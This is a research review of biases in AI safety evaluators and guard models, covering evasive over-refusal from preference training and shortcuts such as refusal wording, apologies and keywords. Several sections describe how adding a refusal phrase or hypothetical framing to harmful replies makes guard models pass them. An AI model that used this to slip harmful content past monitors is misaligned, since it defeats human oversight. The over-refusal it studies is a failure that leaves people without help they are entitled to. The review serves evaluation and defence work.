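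Later in 2022, Anthropic's researchers gave a somewhat different explanation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported that the earlier assistant often refused controversial questions, and that one objectionable query could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to workers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests. They mentioned the practice of choosing the more harmful reply only in a footnote, as another possible cause. Both this explanation and their earlier one, that the data lacked good engaged replies, may be right.

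For its new comparison tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer a reply that explained the model's objections over an evasive one when the two were equally harmless. The older model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness then had a far smaller lead in harmlessness over a model trained only for helpfulness than it had in the first paper. Its score also fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. Anthropic had also switched to a different pool of workers, but the researchers attribute the change in results to the instructions. The new instructions applied only to the tests, and the older model's preference data, collected earlier, remained unchanged.

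The paper's new assistant was "virtually never evasive". Its preference model learned about harm from 182,831 comparisons that a language model had labelled according to written principles, with no human labels for harm. Better labels may not be the only reason the assistant was so rarely evasive, because it also had a different starting point. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had trained it on replies that a model had revised to remove harmful content, and those revisions were rarely evasive either.

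Preference training can have a similar effect without human labels. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Adversarial DPO*, had a 7-billion-parameter chatbot write replies to dialogues from Anthropic's dataset, and had a second language model choose between them. After training on those choices, the chatbot's toxic replies to adversarial dialogues fell from 4.7% to 0.1%, but its evasive replies rose from 35.1% to 56.0%. Evasive replies also rose in ordinary conversation, from 9.4% to 23.7%. These figures measure the chatbot's behavior, so they are only indirect evidence of what the second model preferred.

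### False alarms in current guard models

A guard model that followed the crude rule would flag nearly every ordinary answer, and at least one current model clearly does not. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives false positive rates for Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) on answers to five sets of ordinary questions, mostly about mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The average was 0.07%, and the model flagged nothing on three of the five sets. But a school mathematics problem looks nothing like an attack, so engagement could still count against a reply when the prompt is alarming.

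*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, running 18 guard models on 5,000 exchanges. The prompts combined attacks with ordinary prompts from WildChat. The replies came from two safety-trained models and from versions of the same models edited to suppress refusals. Three other language models labelled the results by majority vote, classing 45% of the final replies as unsafe.

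Among the guard models, Google's ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged harmless content much more often than they missed harmful content. The reverse was true of WildGuard, Llama Guard 1, Llama Guard 4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard was the most balanced on final replies, with its larger version flagging 14.8% of harmless replies and missing 10.6% of harmful ones.

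Two of these results count against a simple version of the argument. WildGuard was trained on WildGuardMix, where harmless answers to harmful prompts are scarce, yet it still tends to be too lenient. ShieldGemma and the first three generations of Llama Guard were all trained partly on Anthropic's dialogues, but some of them flag too much and others too little. Red-team data alone evidently do not determine which way a guard model errs. The rest of the training data, the harm policy and the threshold for flagging must matter too.

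An overall false positive rate can also hide the problem, because the harmless replies in *TRACE* include refusals and answers to ordinary prompts, which should be easy for most guard models to classify. If one harmless reply in ten were a careful answer to an attack, a guard model that flagged half of those and no other harmless replies would have a false positive rate of only 5%. A lenient overall record like WildGuard's is therefore weak evidence about how a guard model classifies harmless engagement.

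### Rewards that give credit for partial answers

Some developers now reward harmless engagement on purpose. OpenAI's older policy on illicit behaviour was based mainly on the prompt, and the model had to refuse if a user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. This worked badly when intent was unclear. OpenAI's o3 model answered a neutrally worded question about a firing circuit for pyrotechnics in full detail, but refused a blunter request for the same information. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The new policy is based on whether the reply itself would materially lower the barrier to harm.

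The reward for a reply is

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *s* is a safety score from 0 (a severe violation) to 1 (full compliance with the policy), and *h* is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. A reply can earn helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering safe alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal. With invented numbers, a complete and dangerous answer might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A polite refusal with some alternatives might have *h* = 0.4 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.4. A safe partial answer with *h* = 0.7 and *s* = 1 would earn 0.7 and win.

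The scheme depends on an accurate safety score. If the evaluator marked that partial answer down to *s* = 0.5 for engaging with the request, the answer's reward would fall to 0.35, and training would favour the refusal again. OpenAI's safety score measures how well a reply follows a written policy for its category of harm, which may make this error less likely.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the style of safety training and ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The new style made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear. Otherwise, replies were about equally safe, apart from a small rise in violations on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself,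 on which a bare refusal gets the lowest mark. But human reviewers who never saw OpenAI's policy also favored the new model. They rated 90% of its replies safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse, and found its reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

These results show that a model can engage harmlessly with risky prompts and that people like it when it does. They do not show how an evaluator trained on red-team data would score such replies. That question is now more pressing, because models trained this way will produce more of the replies that older training sets lack.

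*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) takes a simpler approach. On harmless prompts, it averages a general helpfulness score with the verdict of a judge that penalises refusals. The paper also rates the severity of refusals on a five-level scale, which separates a reply that declines the exact request but offers a useful safe alternative (level 2) from one that shuts the conversation down (level 5). The averaged reward applies only to harmless prompts, so it gives no credit for a careful answer to a harmful prompt.

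### Other explanations

An evaluator may mark down harmless engagement because its training data lacked examples of it, or because it was instructed to. For unsafe prompts, the grading instructions in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) require the judge to look for an immediate refusal and penalise "any compliance". A judge that followed them would mark down a harmless partial answer whatever data it had learned from. Instructions could have the same effect on human labellers, as they apparently did at Anthropic. However, WildGuardMix labels 2,294 engaged replies to harmful prompts as harmless, so its labels cannot be explained entirely by an instruction to treat engagement as harm.

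A cautious policy can also lead an evaluator to flag engaged replies. Under OpenAI's newer policy, if a user says outright that they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even if the information requested is general enough to be allowed otherwise. An evaluator that flags an engaged reply in such a case is applying the policy correctly. Wu and colleagues describe a less defensible example, in which an OpenAI guard model that applies whatever policy the user supplies flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice. The policy had a category for inappropriate financial suggestions, and the model applied it too broadly. The category's broad wording seems a likelier cause than a shortage of harmless answers in training.

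Errors in the labels could also affect these counts. *GLiGuard* (2026), on another guard model, examined prompts that the model had flagged but the benchmark labelled harmless, and found that a notable portion of those labels were debatable. Labels for replies are probably worse. GPT-4 disagreed with the human majority about harm in a reply 18% of the time. If the same share of the WildGuardMix labels in the table above were wrong, that would be about 3,800 labels, well over the 2,294 engaged replies marked harmless. The true number of harmless engaged replies could therefore be much higher or much lower. If labellers tended to mark such replies harmful by mistake, a guard model would learn from the labels to treat engagement as a sign of harm, even without a selection effect.

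These explanations imply different fixes. If the data lack harmless engaged replies, adding some with correct labels should help. If the instructions or the policy penalise engagement, new examples labelled under the same rules would have the same problem. The Anthropic case probably involved both missing examples and labels that favoured evasion, but the two papers don't show how much each contributed.

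### Varying engagement while holding harm fixed

A direct test would have the evaluator rate only the harmfulness of two harmless replies to the same prompt, one that engages and one that refuses. The replies would be similar in length and tone. Anthropic's two papers, the 2026 audit, and *TRACE* do not include this test.

Two benchmarks for reward models, a class that includes preference models, come close. *RewardBench* (2024) includes 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words. It pairs an answer to each prompt with a full or partial refusal, and the reward model should score the answer higher. *RM-Bench* (2024) does the same with prompts such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and generates its refusals by instructing GPT-4o to be over-cautious. Both replies in these pairs should be harmless, so a reward model that prefers the refusal is making a mistake.

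But the answer is also more useful than the refusal, and these models score overall quality. A model that gives heavy weight to usefulness could pass the test even if it rates the answer as more harmful. The prompts in these pairs are also all harmless, whereas WildGuardMix and GR-Train have too few harmless answers to harmful prompts.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) add an apology to a reply without changing its content, which varies the refusal wording but not the engagement. They also explain why high agreement with human labels doesn't show that a judge is recognizing safety. If 80% of the safe replies in a test set contained an apology, a judge could score well just by spotting apologies. WildGuardMix has a similar imbalance, since 82% of its harmless replies to harmful prompts are refusals.

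## Refusal wording as a sign of safety

A guard model that treats engagement as a sign of harm will flag careful, harmless answers. The link between refusal and harmlessness in its training data can cause this mistake and also the opposite one, passing a harmful reply because it contains the wording of a refusal.

In GR-Train, the odds that a reply to a harmful prompt was harmful were about 7 to 1 when the model engaged and about 1 to 172 when it refused, which is lower by a factor of roughly 1,250. Suppose a guard model treated refusal wording and the rest of the reply as independent evidence. Adding refusal wording to a reply that would otherwise get a 99.9% probability of harm would lower that probability to about 44%, and the guard would probably let the reply through.

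Real guard models could learn to discount refusal wording when harmful instructions follow it, but only if their training data includes harmful replies that contain refusals. GR-Train and WildGuardMix have far fewer of these than of harmless replies that engage with the request, so refusal wording should mislead guard models more than engagement does.

### Adding a refusal phrase to harmful replies

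Feng and colleagues tested nine guard models on replies already labelled harmful, 282 from WildGuardMix's test set (WildGuardTest) and 394 from the Aegis 2.0 test set. They inserted a short refusal phrase at the beginning, middle or end of each reply and changed nothing else, so the harmful content remained. The phrases were based on the most common refusals in WildGuardMix. Because any added sentence might change a guard model's classification, they also inserted three control sentences without a refusal, one of them an irrelevant fact.

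Their main measure is the detection failure rate. A harmful reply counts as a failure if the guard labels the original harmful but labels it harmless with at least one of the three phrases added. The rate divides failures by all harmful replies, including those the guard missed from the start, so it can't exceed the guard's recall. It describes the worst of three attempts rather than the effect of a typical phrase.

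The table gives the results on WildGuardTest with the added sentence at the beginning. (1B means one billion parameters.)

| Guard model | Recall on original replies | Failure rate, refusal phrases | Failure rate, control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.09% | 4.61% |
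| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6% | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2% | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard, trained on WildGuardMix, did worst. It caught 67.4% of the original replies, but only 29.7% were still caught with each of the three phrases. A single phrase produced the whole effect, so the high failure rate does not depend on testing the guard with three phrases. On the Aegis 2.0 test set, its failure rate was 54.8% with the phrase at the beginning and 59.4% with it at the end. The GuardReasoner models, trained on GR-Train, also had failure rates well above their control rates.

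The two Nemotron models were close to theirs. One was trained on Aegis 2.0 and the other on a dataset derived from it. Aegis 2.0 includes extra safe replies that do more than refuse. With these replies included, a refusal still predicts harmlessness, but more of the harmless class lacks refusal wording, so the wording is less useful for recognising that class as a whole. This may be why the two models rely on it less.

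This table gives only weak evidence of a shortcut in the larger Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard models, because refusal phrases flipped only about six more replies out of 282 than the controls did. Llama Guard 3 failed more often when the phrase came at the end of the reply, with failure rates on Aegis 2.0 of 39.1% for the small version and 23.9% for the large one. However, Feng and colleagues report controls only for the beginning of the reply, so some of that effect could come from adding any closing sentence.

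The meaning of the phrase seems to matter more than its particular words. An apology alone flipped WildGuard's verdict on 7.1% of the harmful replies, and a bare statement of inability flipped it on 4.6%. A complete refusal flipped it on 21.4% without an apology and 37.7% with one. A fragment that used some of the same words without refusing flipped none.

Smaller models were generally more vulnerable. In each of the three families with two sizes, the smaller model's failure rate was 6 to 7.5 percentage points higher, averaged over both test sets and all three positions. The smaller model failed more often in 16 of the 18 individual comparisons. A plausible reason is that smaller models are worse at judging the content and so rely more on easy features like refusal wording, but the experiment did not test this.

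### Changes in the guard's own refusal label

A guard might pass these replies because it misclassifies them as real refusals. Feng and colleagues could check this because five of the nine models report refusal and harm separately.

When a phrase flipped WildGuard's harm label to harmless, it also flipped the refusal label from engaged to refused in 62% of cases. Over all combinations of reply and phrase, the refusal label flipped this way 33% of the time. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, the corresponding figures were only 19% and 10%. The smaller GuardReasoner had a refusal flip in 66% of the cases where the harm label flipped, and the other two models fell in between.

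Some of the failures, especially those of WildGuard and the smaller GuardReasoner, happened because the guard mistook the reply for a refusal, but many happened without any change in the refusal label. Comparing the two labels would therefore not fix the whole problem, because a rule that sent every supposed refusal for a second check would miss replies that the guard had correctly marked as engaged but wrongly marked as harmless.

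### Removing the shortcut from a trained guard

Feng and colleagues tried a less demanding repair than retraining a guard on better data. They found the parts of a trained guard that produce the shortcut and switched them off. They did this for seven of the nine guards, leaving out the two Nemotron models because these had little to fix.

A language model's layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and neurons, which process the information at each position. The researchers froze the guard's weights and trained an on-off switch for every head and neuron. The components left on had to reproduce the guard's correct verdicts, and those switched off had to reproduce its mistaken ones when run without the rest. A penalty kept the switched-off group small.

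The researchers trained most guards on 300 harmful replies whose labels had flipped when a phrase was added, and on 150 ordinary replies, half of them refusals, to protect normal behaviour. After training, they permanently disabled the switched-off group, which was between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components.

The average failure rate on WildGuardTest fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. The training examples had phrases only at the beginning, but the rate also fell for phrases in the middle (from 7.7% to 2.3%) and at the end (from 12.2% to 2.8%), so the same components seem to be involved wherever the phrase appears. The failure rate also fell on BeaverTails, a dataset not used in the repair, from 17.0% to 4.0%.

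The failure rate alone can also be misleading, because a guard that flags very little has few verdicts that can flip. When the researchers disabled only neurons in WildGuard, its failure rate dropped to zero, but its recall on the original replies also fell from 67% to 30%. Disabling heads and neurons together avoided this, and average recall across the seven guards rose from 71.6% to 76.7%.

Recall improved, but the published recall and F1 scores imply that all seven guards also wrongly flagged more of the 1,406 harmless replies in WildGuardTest than before. Total false alarms rose from 366 to 566, and the two Llama Guard 3 models accounted for 142 of the extra 200. The repair may therefore work partly by making guards more likely to flag replies in general. A developer who adopted it would need to check that it did not make over-refusal worse.

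The guards could still recognise real refusals after the components were disabled. Among the five that report refusals, average recall for refusals fell from 98.9% to 96.9%, while the share of harmful replies that a phrase could make them mislabel as refusals fell from 25.3% to 7.7%. This suggests that recognising refusals and inferring harmlessness from them rely on at least partly separate components, since disabling shared ones should have damaged both abilities.

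### Separate internal signals for harm and refusal

Research on chatbots has found a similar separation. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that models represent harm with a different direction from the "refusal direction" identified in earlier work. The refusal direction is a pattern in a model's internal activations that makes the model refuse when researchers add it. Many researchers had assumed that this direction also represented harm.

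They recorded activations at the end of the user's instruction and again after the fixed formatting text that comes before the reply. The informative cases are those in which the model answered a harmful prompt or refused a harmless one. When the model answered a harmful prompt, the activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful prompts, but at the later point they resembled those for other prompts that the model answered.

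This is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also altered the activations. They gave models a harmless instruction, then asked whether it could cause harm and required the answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the question, adding either direction could make a model refuse a harmless instruction.

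In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked whether the refusal direction makes a model decline to answer or only makes it produce refusal words such as "No". The researchers replied that it may only elicit refusal words. If so, chatbots may represent the wording of refusal more clearly than the act of refusing, and adding refusal phrases to harmful replies exploits the same difference.

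In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, a later study of 15 open models, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) support the separation but find the harm signal unreliable. After they corrected for the fact that some prompts make most models refuse, the signal at the end of the instruction had little to do with whether a particular model refused, while the later signal closely followed that model's decision.

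They then tested Latent Guard, a detector that Zhao and colleagues had built on the earlier signal, on prompts reworded to disguise whether they were harmful. It caught 23% of the harmful ones, while the models' own refusals caught 32% with the same number of false alarms. Zhao and colleagues had reported that Latent Guard performed at least as well as Llama Guard 3, but on these prompts Llama Guard 3 did better in all 15 comparisons.

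Both studies examined chatbots reading prompts, whereas a guard model judges replies. Their results make it plausible that a guard built from such a chatbot could judge harm without relying on refusal wording. But if the guard's harm signal is as weak as the one Mishra and colleagues measured, training could still teach the guard to use refusal wording as well.

### Apologies and general-purpose judges

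Like guard models, general language models can have this bias when used as safety judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 of them, from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. Each model compared two replies at a time and chose the safer one or called a tie.

In the simplest test, the two replies were identical except that one began with an added apology. The right answer was always a tie, though a judge that picked each version equally often would have no overall bias. Net preference was measured as the share of choices for the apologetic version minus the share for the other. It was 97% for GPT-4 Turbo, 83% for GPT-4o, and between 39% and 76% for seven other judges. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, at −2%, while the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology, at −49%.

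These numbers overstate the practical effect. When two replies are otherwise identical, a judge that gives the apology even slight credit can choose the apologetic version every time. Some of the replies were safe, so preferring the apology did not always mean overlooking harm.

The second test was more realistic. The judges compared replies from two different chatbots, and the researchers added apologies to all the replies from one of them. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, this raised that chatbot's win rate by 15%. Nine of the 11 judges shifted by more than 2%, eight in favour of the apologetic chatbot and one, Command R, against it. Shifts of this size matter because competing chatbots often differ by less.

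Checking a judge against human labels would not reveal a preference for apologies. Llama 3 70B agreed with human annotators 71% of the time, tying with a panel of large models for the highest rate, yet had a net preference of 66% for the apology. Command R Plus was the most resistant to apologies but had one of the lowest agreement rates, at 62%. In most model families, larger judges agreed with people more often, but they were not consistently more resistant in the test with identical replies. A panel of three judges, chosen partly because some of their biases ran in opposite directions, did better than most individual judges but still favoured apologies.

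Those judges are now old, and some newer ones are much more robust. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 300 harmful replies from a public collection of jailbreak results and added a refusal to the start of each, followed by a phrase presenting the content as hypothetical. This changed 19.9% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts from unsafe to safe and 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's, but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 0.3% of those from gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI guard model. Because the addition combined a refusal with hypothetical framing, the study can't show which caused the changes.

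The instructions given to the judge, GPT-4o mini, made a large difference. The original ones warned that a reply may start with a refusal and still be unsafe. With shorter instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content, it changed just 1.7% of its verdicts, so it could evidently recognise most of the harm all along.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the reverse by opening 300 refusals with a false promise to provide the requested information. GPT-4o mini changed 1.9% of its correct verdicts from safe to unsafe, and Llama Guard 4 changed none. These false promises had little effect on the two evaluators that refusal wording misled most. This fits the prediction from the training counts, but the responses were still refusals, so the test provides little evidence about how these models treat answers that really engage with the request.

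### Where the bias comes from

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges are general chatbots, not classifiers trained on labelled attacks, so the labels in guard models' training sets can't be the only source of the bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest a broader source: chatbots commonly apologise when they refuse unsafe requests, so apologies and safe replies tend to occur together.

A judge could have learned this association during its own safety training, in which a polite refusal is often the approved reply to an attack. That would be much the same selection effect at an earlier stage. The association could also have come from chatbot conversations in the judge's general training data. The developers have not released the data outsiders would need to distinguish between these explanations.

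A guard model could inherit from its starting model a bias toward treating refusal wording as a sign of safety. Qwen3Guard, for example, began as chat versions of Qwen3. Its later training could have reinforced the bias, because the unsafe replies came from base models that seldom refuse, so few of those replies would contain refusals, though *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* does not give counts of refusals by harm label. The team wrote matching safe and unsafe prompts so that superficial wording would not predict the label, but the report mentions no similar step for replies.

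Inheritance alone doesn't easily explain why WildGuard is so much more vulnerable than the Nemotron models. The results are consistent with an effect of training data, since the guards known to have learned from the most lopsided data have some of the highest failure rates, and those that learned from more varied safe replies have the lowest. But this compares existing products, which also differ in size, starting model, labelling policy and training method. With only three guards in one group and two in the other, any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

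A stronger test would train the same starting model twice, once on WildGuardMix unchanged and once on a version that includes some harmful replies containing refusals, with the same number of examples in each. If the guard learns the shortcut because the data lacks such replies, the second guard should fail much less often. Feng and colleagues did not run this experiment. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, ran a comparable one on the wording of prompts, fine-tuning Qwen3Guard with and without blunter and softer versions of the same harmful requests. On requests that a chatbot would answer, recall rose from 24% to 98% with the reworded versions and to only 42% without them.

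## Prompt wording and dataset of origin as signs of harm

Many guard models also label prompts, and the way developers assemble those prompts can cause a similar problem. Red-teamers supply plenty of harmful prompts but few harmless ones, so developers generate harmless prompts separately or borrow them from datasets built for other purposes. Any difference in wording or format between the two sources then predicts the label, even if it is unrelated to harm.

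A classifier could learn these differences as particular words and sentence forms, or as features that identify the dataset a prompt came from. These two shortcuts overlap because a dataset's typical wording also helps identify it.

### Questions that look safe and commands that look harmful

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, searched WildGuard's training prompts for words that go with each label. They scored every word by its local mutual information with the label,

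LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*) × log [*p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*)].

Here *p*(*w*, *y*) is how often the word *w* and the label *y* occur together, *p*(*y* | *w*) is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label, and *p*(*y*) is the label's overall share. The logarithm is zero if the word is unrelated to the label, and positive if the two occur together more often than by chance. Multiplying by *p*(*w*, *y*) favours common words, which can help a classifier on many prompts.

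Suppose, as an invented example, that half the text in a training set comes from safe prompts. A word that makes up 1% of the text, with 80% of its occurrences in safe prompts, scores 0.008 × log₂ 1.6, or about 0.0054. A word that makes up 0.001% of the text and occurs only in safe prompts is a more reliable sign of a safe prompt, but it scores 0.00001, which is over 500 times smaller.

In WildGuard's data, the five items most strongly associated with the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Words associated with the harmful label included "Write", "Generate" and "Create". The safe prompts tend to be questions, such as how to crush the competition, while the harmful ones tend to be commands, such as to write a blog post shaming a teenager. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this to the language models that generated most of the data, whose output often follows consistent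 patterns. In real use, people often ask dangerous questions and give harmless commands.

A pattern in the data does not prove that a guard model uses it, so the researchers ran two tests. First, they strung together up to 100 randomly chosen harm-associated words. The resulting strings were meaningless and should have counted as safe. WildGuard and NemoGuard, an NVIDIA guard model, generally flagged more of these strings as the number of words grew, and flagged them more often than strings of random words. But the list included words like "controversial" and "against", so the guards may have been responding partly to an unpleasant subject.

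Second, they added safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard then missed as many as 20 of them and NemoGuard as many as 135. Judging by their recall on the same benchmark, the two models would have missed about 5 and 40 without the added words. The training data would predict a larger effect on WildGuard. Safe-associated words make up 33% of the average safe prompt and 10% of the average harmful one in WildGuard's data, but 29% and 25% in NemoGuard's, so relying on these words would have helped WildGuard much more in training. Something besides the strength of this pattern must affect how much a guard relies on it.

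### Why WildGuard's precision falls on other benchmarks

Tasawong and colleagues also tested six guard models on six benchmarks. WildGuard's precision was 92.6% on its own test set and 39.9% on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. The table compares WildGuard's results with the wording of the harmless prompts in each benchmark.

| Data | Safe-associated words in harmless prompts | Harm-associated words in harmless prompts | WildGuard's recall | WildGuard's precision |
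|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training set | 33.0% | 16.5% | – | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| WildGuard's test set | 17.5% | 27.6% | 85.1% | 92.6% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 99.2% | 39.9% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 91.2% | 57.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 7.3% | 26.3% | 95.8% | 58.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 99.0% | 68.8% |

The researchers attribute the false alarms to harmless prompts whose keywords differ from those in the training data. XSTest fits this explanation, since its harmless prompts have nearly the same mix of words as the training set and WildGuard's precision on XSTest is excellent. But OR-Bench's harmless prompts use much the same mix of words as those in WildGuard's own test set, so keywords alone cannot explain the fall in precision from 92.6% to 39.9%.

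OR-Bench's selection of prompts probably explains more of the fall. *OR-Bench* (2024) generated toxic prompts, had a model rewrite them, and kept the versions that a moderation step judged safe. Tasawong and colleagues took their harmless prompts from the hard subset, which contains only safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest chatbots had rejected. A guard model that shares those chatbots' mistakes will do badly on this subset. This selection effect makes the 39.9% a poor guide to how often WildGuard would flag ordinary harmless prompts.

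The low precision on ToxicChat has a simpler cause. About 7% of its prompts are toxic, whereas a little under half of the prompts in WildGuard's test set are harmful. The false positive rate implied by recall and precision is about 5% on both, so the difference in base rates accounts for nearly all of the drop in precision between the two.

XSTest also provides evidence against a strong version of the keyword theory. Its harmful prompts contain more safe-associated words than its harmless ones (36.2% against 29.4%), yet WildGuard still caught 91.5% of them. WildGuard may rely on keywords in doubtful cases, but it evidently uses much other information as well.

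### Subtracting the effect of keywords

Tasawong and colleagues tried to correct WildGuard's scores without retraining it. They used counterfactual inference, which estimates what the score would have been if the prompt had contained its keywords but no coherent meaning. For each prompt *X*, they shuffled the words, ran the guard model on the scrambled version do(*X*), and subtracted part of that score from the original:

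corrected score = *f*(*X*) − *α* × *λ* × *f*(do(*X*)).

Here *f* is the model's raw score before conversion to a probability, *α* sets the strength of the correction, and *λ* is a weight that depends on how many of the relevant keywords the prompt contains. As an invented example, suppose a positive score means harmful, a harmless command scores 1.0, its scrambled version scores 2.0, *λ* is 0.6 and *α* is 1. The corrected score is then −0.2, so the model no longer flags the command.

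The researchers corrected for each kind of keyword separately and averaged the results over the six benchmarks.

| Correction | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 69.2% | 79.6 |
| Harm-associated words, *α* = 0.6 | 90.9% | 72.7% | 80.8 |
| Harm-associated words, *α* = 1 | 86.3% | 75.0% | 80.2 |
| Safe-associated words, *α* = 1 | 95.0% | 65.1% | 77.2 |

Correcting for harm-associated words reduced false alarms but increased the number of harmful prompts missed, and correcting for safe-associated words did the reverse. The best F1 score was only 1.2 points above the original.

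One problem is that shuffling a prompt does not remove its subject. A scrambled request for help with explosives still contains the word "explosives", so the correction subtracts some real evidence of harm along with the effect of the shortcut. Raising the threshold for flagging would also trade recall for precision, so only a comparison at equal recall could show whether the correction works better than a higher threshold.

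### Keeping the sentence form and changing the content

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of sentence form. It studies probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. The probes learned to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions with nearly perfect accuracy on new prompts from the same datasets.

The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the content of each harmful prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On prompts adapted from AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes recognised only 21% to 37% of the innocent versions as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded these versions to change their form, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned a good deal about form. However, the researchers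 had asked for substitutes that resembled the original words, which must have produced some odd sentences. The probes may have reacted partly to this oddness, which the rewording would also have removed.

The datasets a developer combines determine which form of prompt looks harmful. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained probes on harmful prompts from a collection called ForbiddenQuestions and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. These probes caught at most 15% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 8% of those in HarmBench, and one caught none of the HarmBench prompts. The probes had probably learned to treat commands as safe because Alpaca's prompts are mostly commands, and most prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench are commands too. In WildGuard's training data, by contrast, commands are a sign of harm.

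When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of the models identified at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench and almost never labelled a harmless instruction unsafe. A guard model may therefore do better than a probe, because its developers retrain the whole language model, usually on far more examples. The probe results show that the shortcut is easy to learn from this kind of data, but not how heavily guard models depend on it.

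### Holding out a whole dataset

The probes that failed on AdvBench had classified prompts from their own training datasets almost perfectly. Fomin measured this difference systematically, using the 105,000 pooled prompts. Two of the 18 datasets were similar enough to merge, leaving 17 for evaluation: six wholly malicious, five wholly benign and six mixed. Fomin's probes were logistic regressions on a model's activations at the end of the user's message.

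Fomin's main measure is AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Researchers usually estimate AUC by cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they shuffle all the prompts, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been the test set. Nearly every test prompt then has similar prompts in the training data, because the training data includes other prompts from the same dataset. Fomin instead trained on 16 datasets, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for each of the 17.

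A classifier using activations from Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. Given one malicious and one benign example, it ranked them in the wrong order 0.4% of the time in the first test and 8.8% in the second. Across four models from three families, the gap in AUC between the two tests ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

Six of the datasets come with official test sets, which allow a comparison dataset by dataset.

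| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (business emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
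| Deepset (political bias and overridden instructions) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron result is the easiest to interpret. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails in the test set when its training data included Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. Without the Enron emails, most of the emails left in the training data probably contained attacks, because two of the other datasets consist largely of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in emails or other material that a model has to process. The classifier would then have learned to treat the email format itself as a sign of an attack.

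The gap remains when datasets with only one label are excluded. On five datasets with both labels, accuracy was 12.5 points lower on average when the classifier had not trained on the dataset. This average excludes the sixth such dataset, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious and had a much larger gap.

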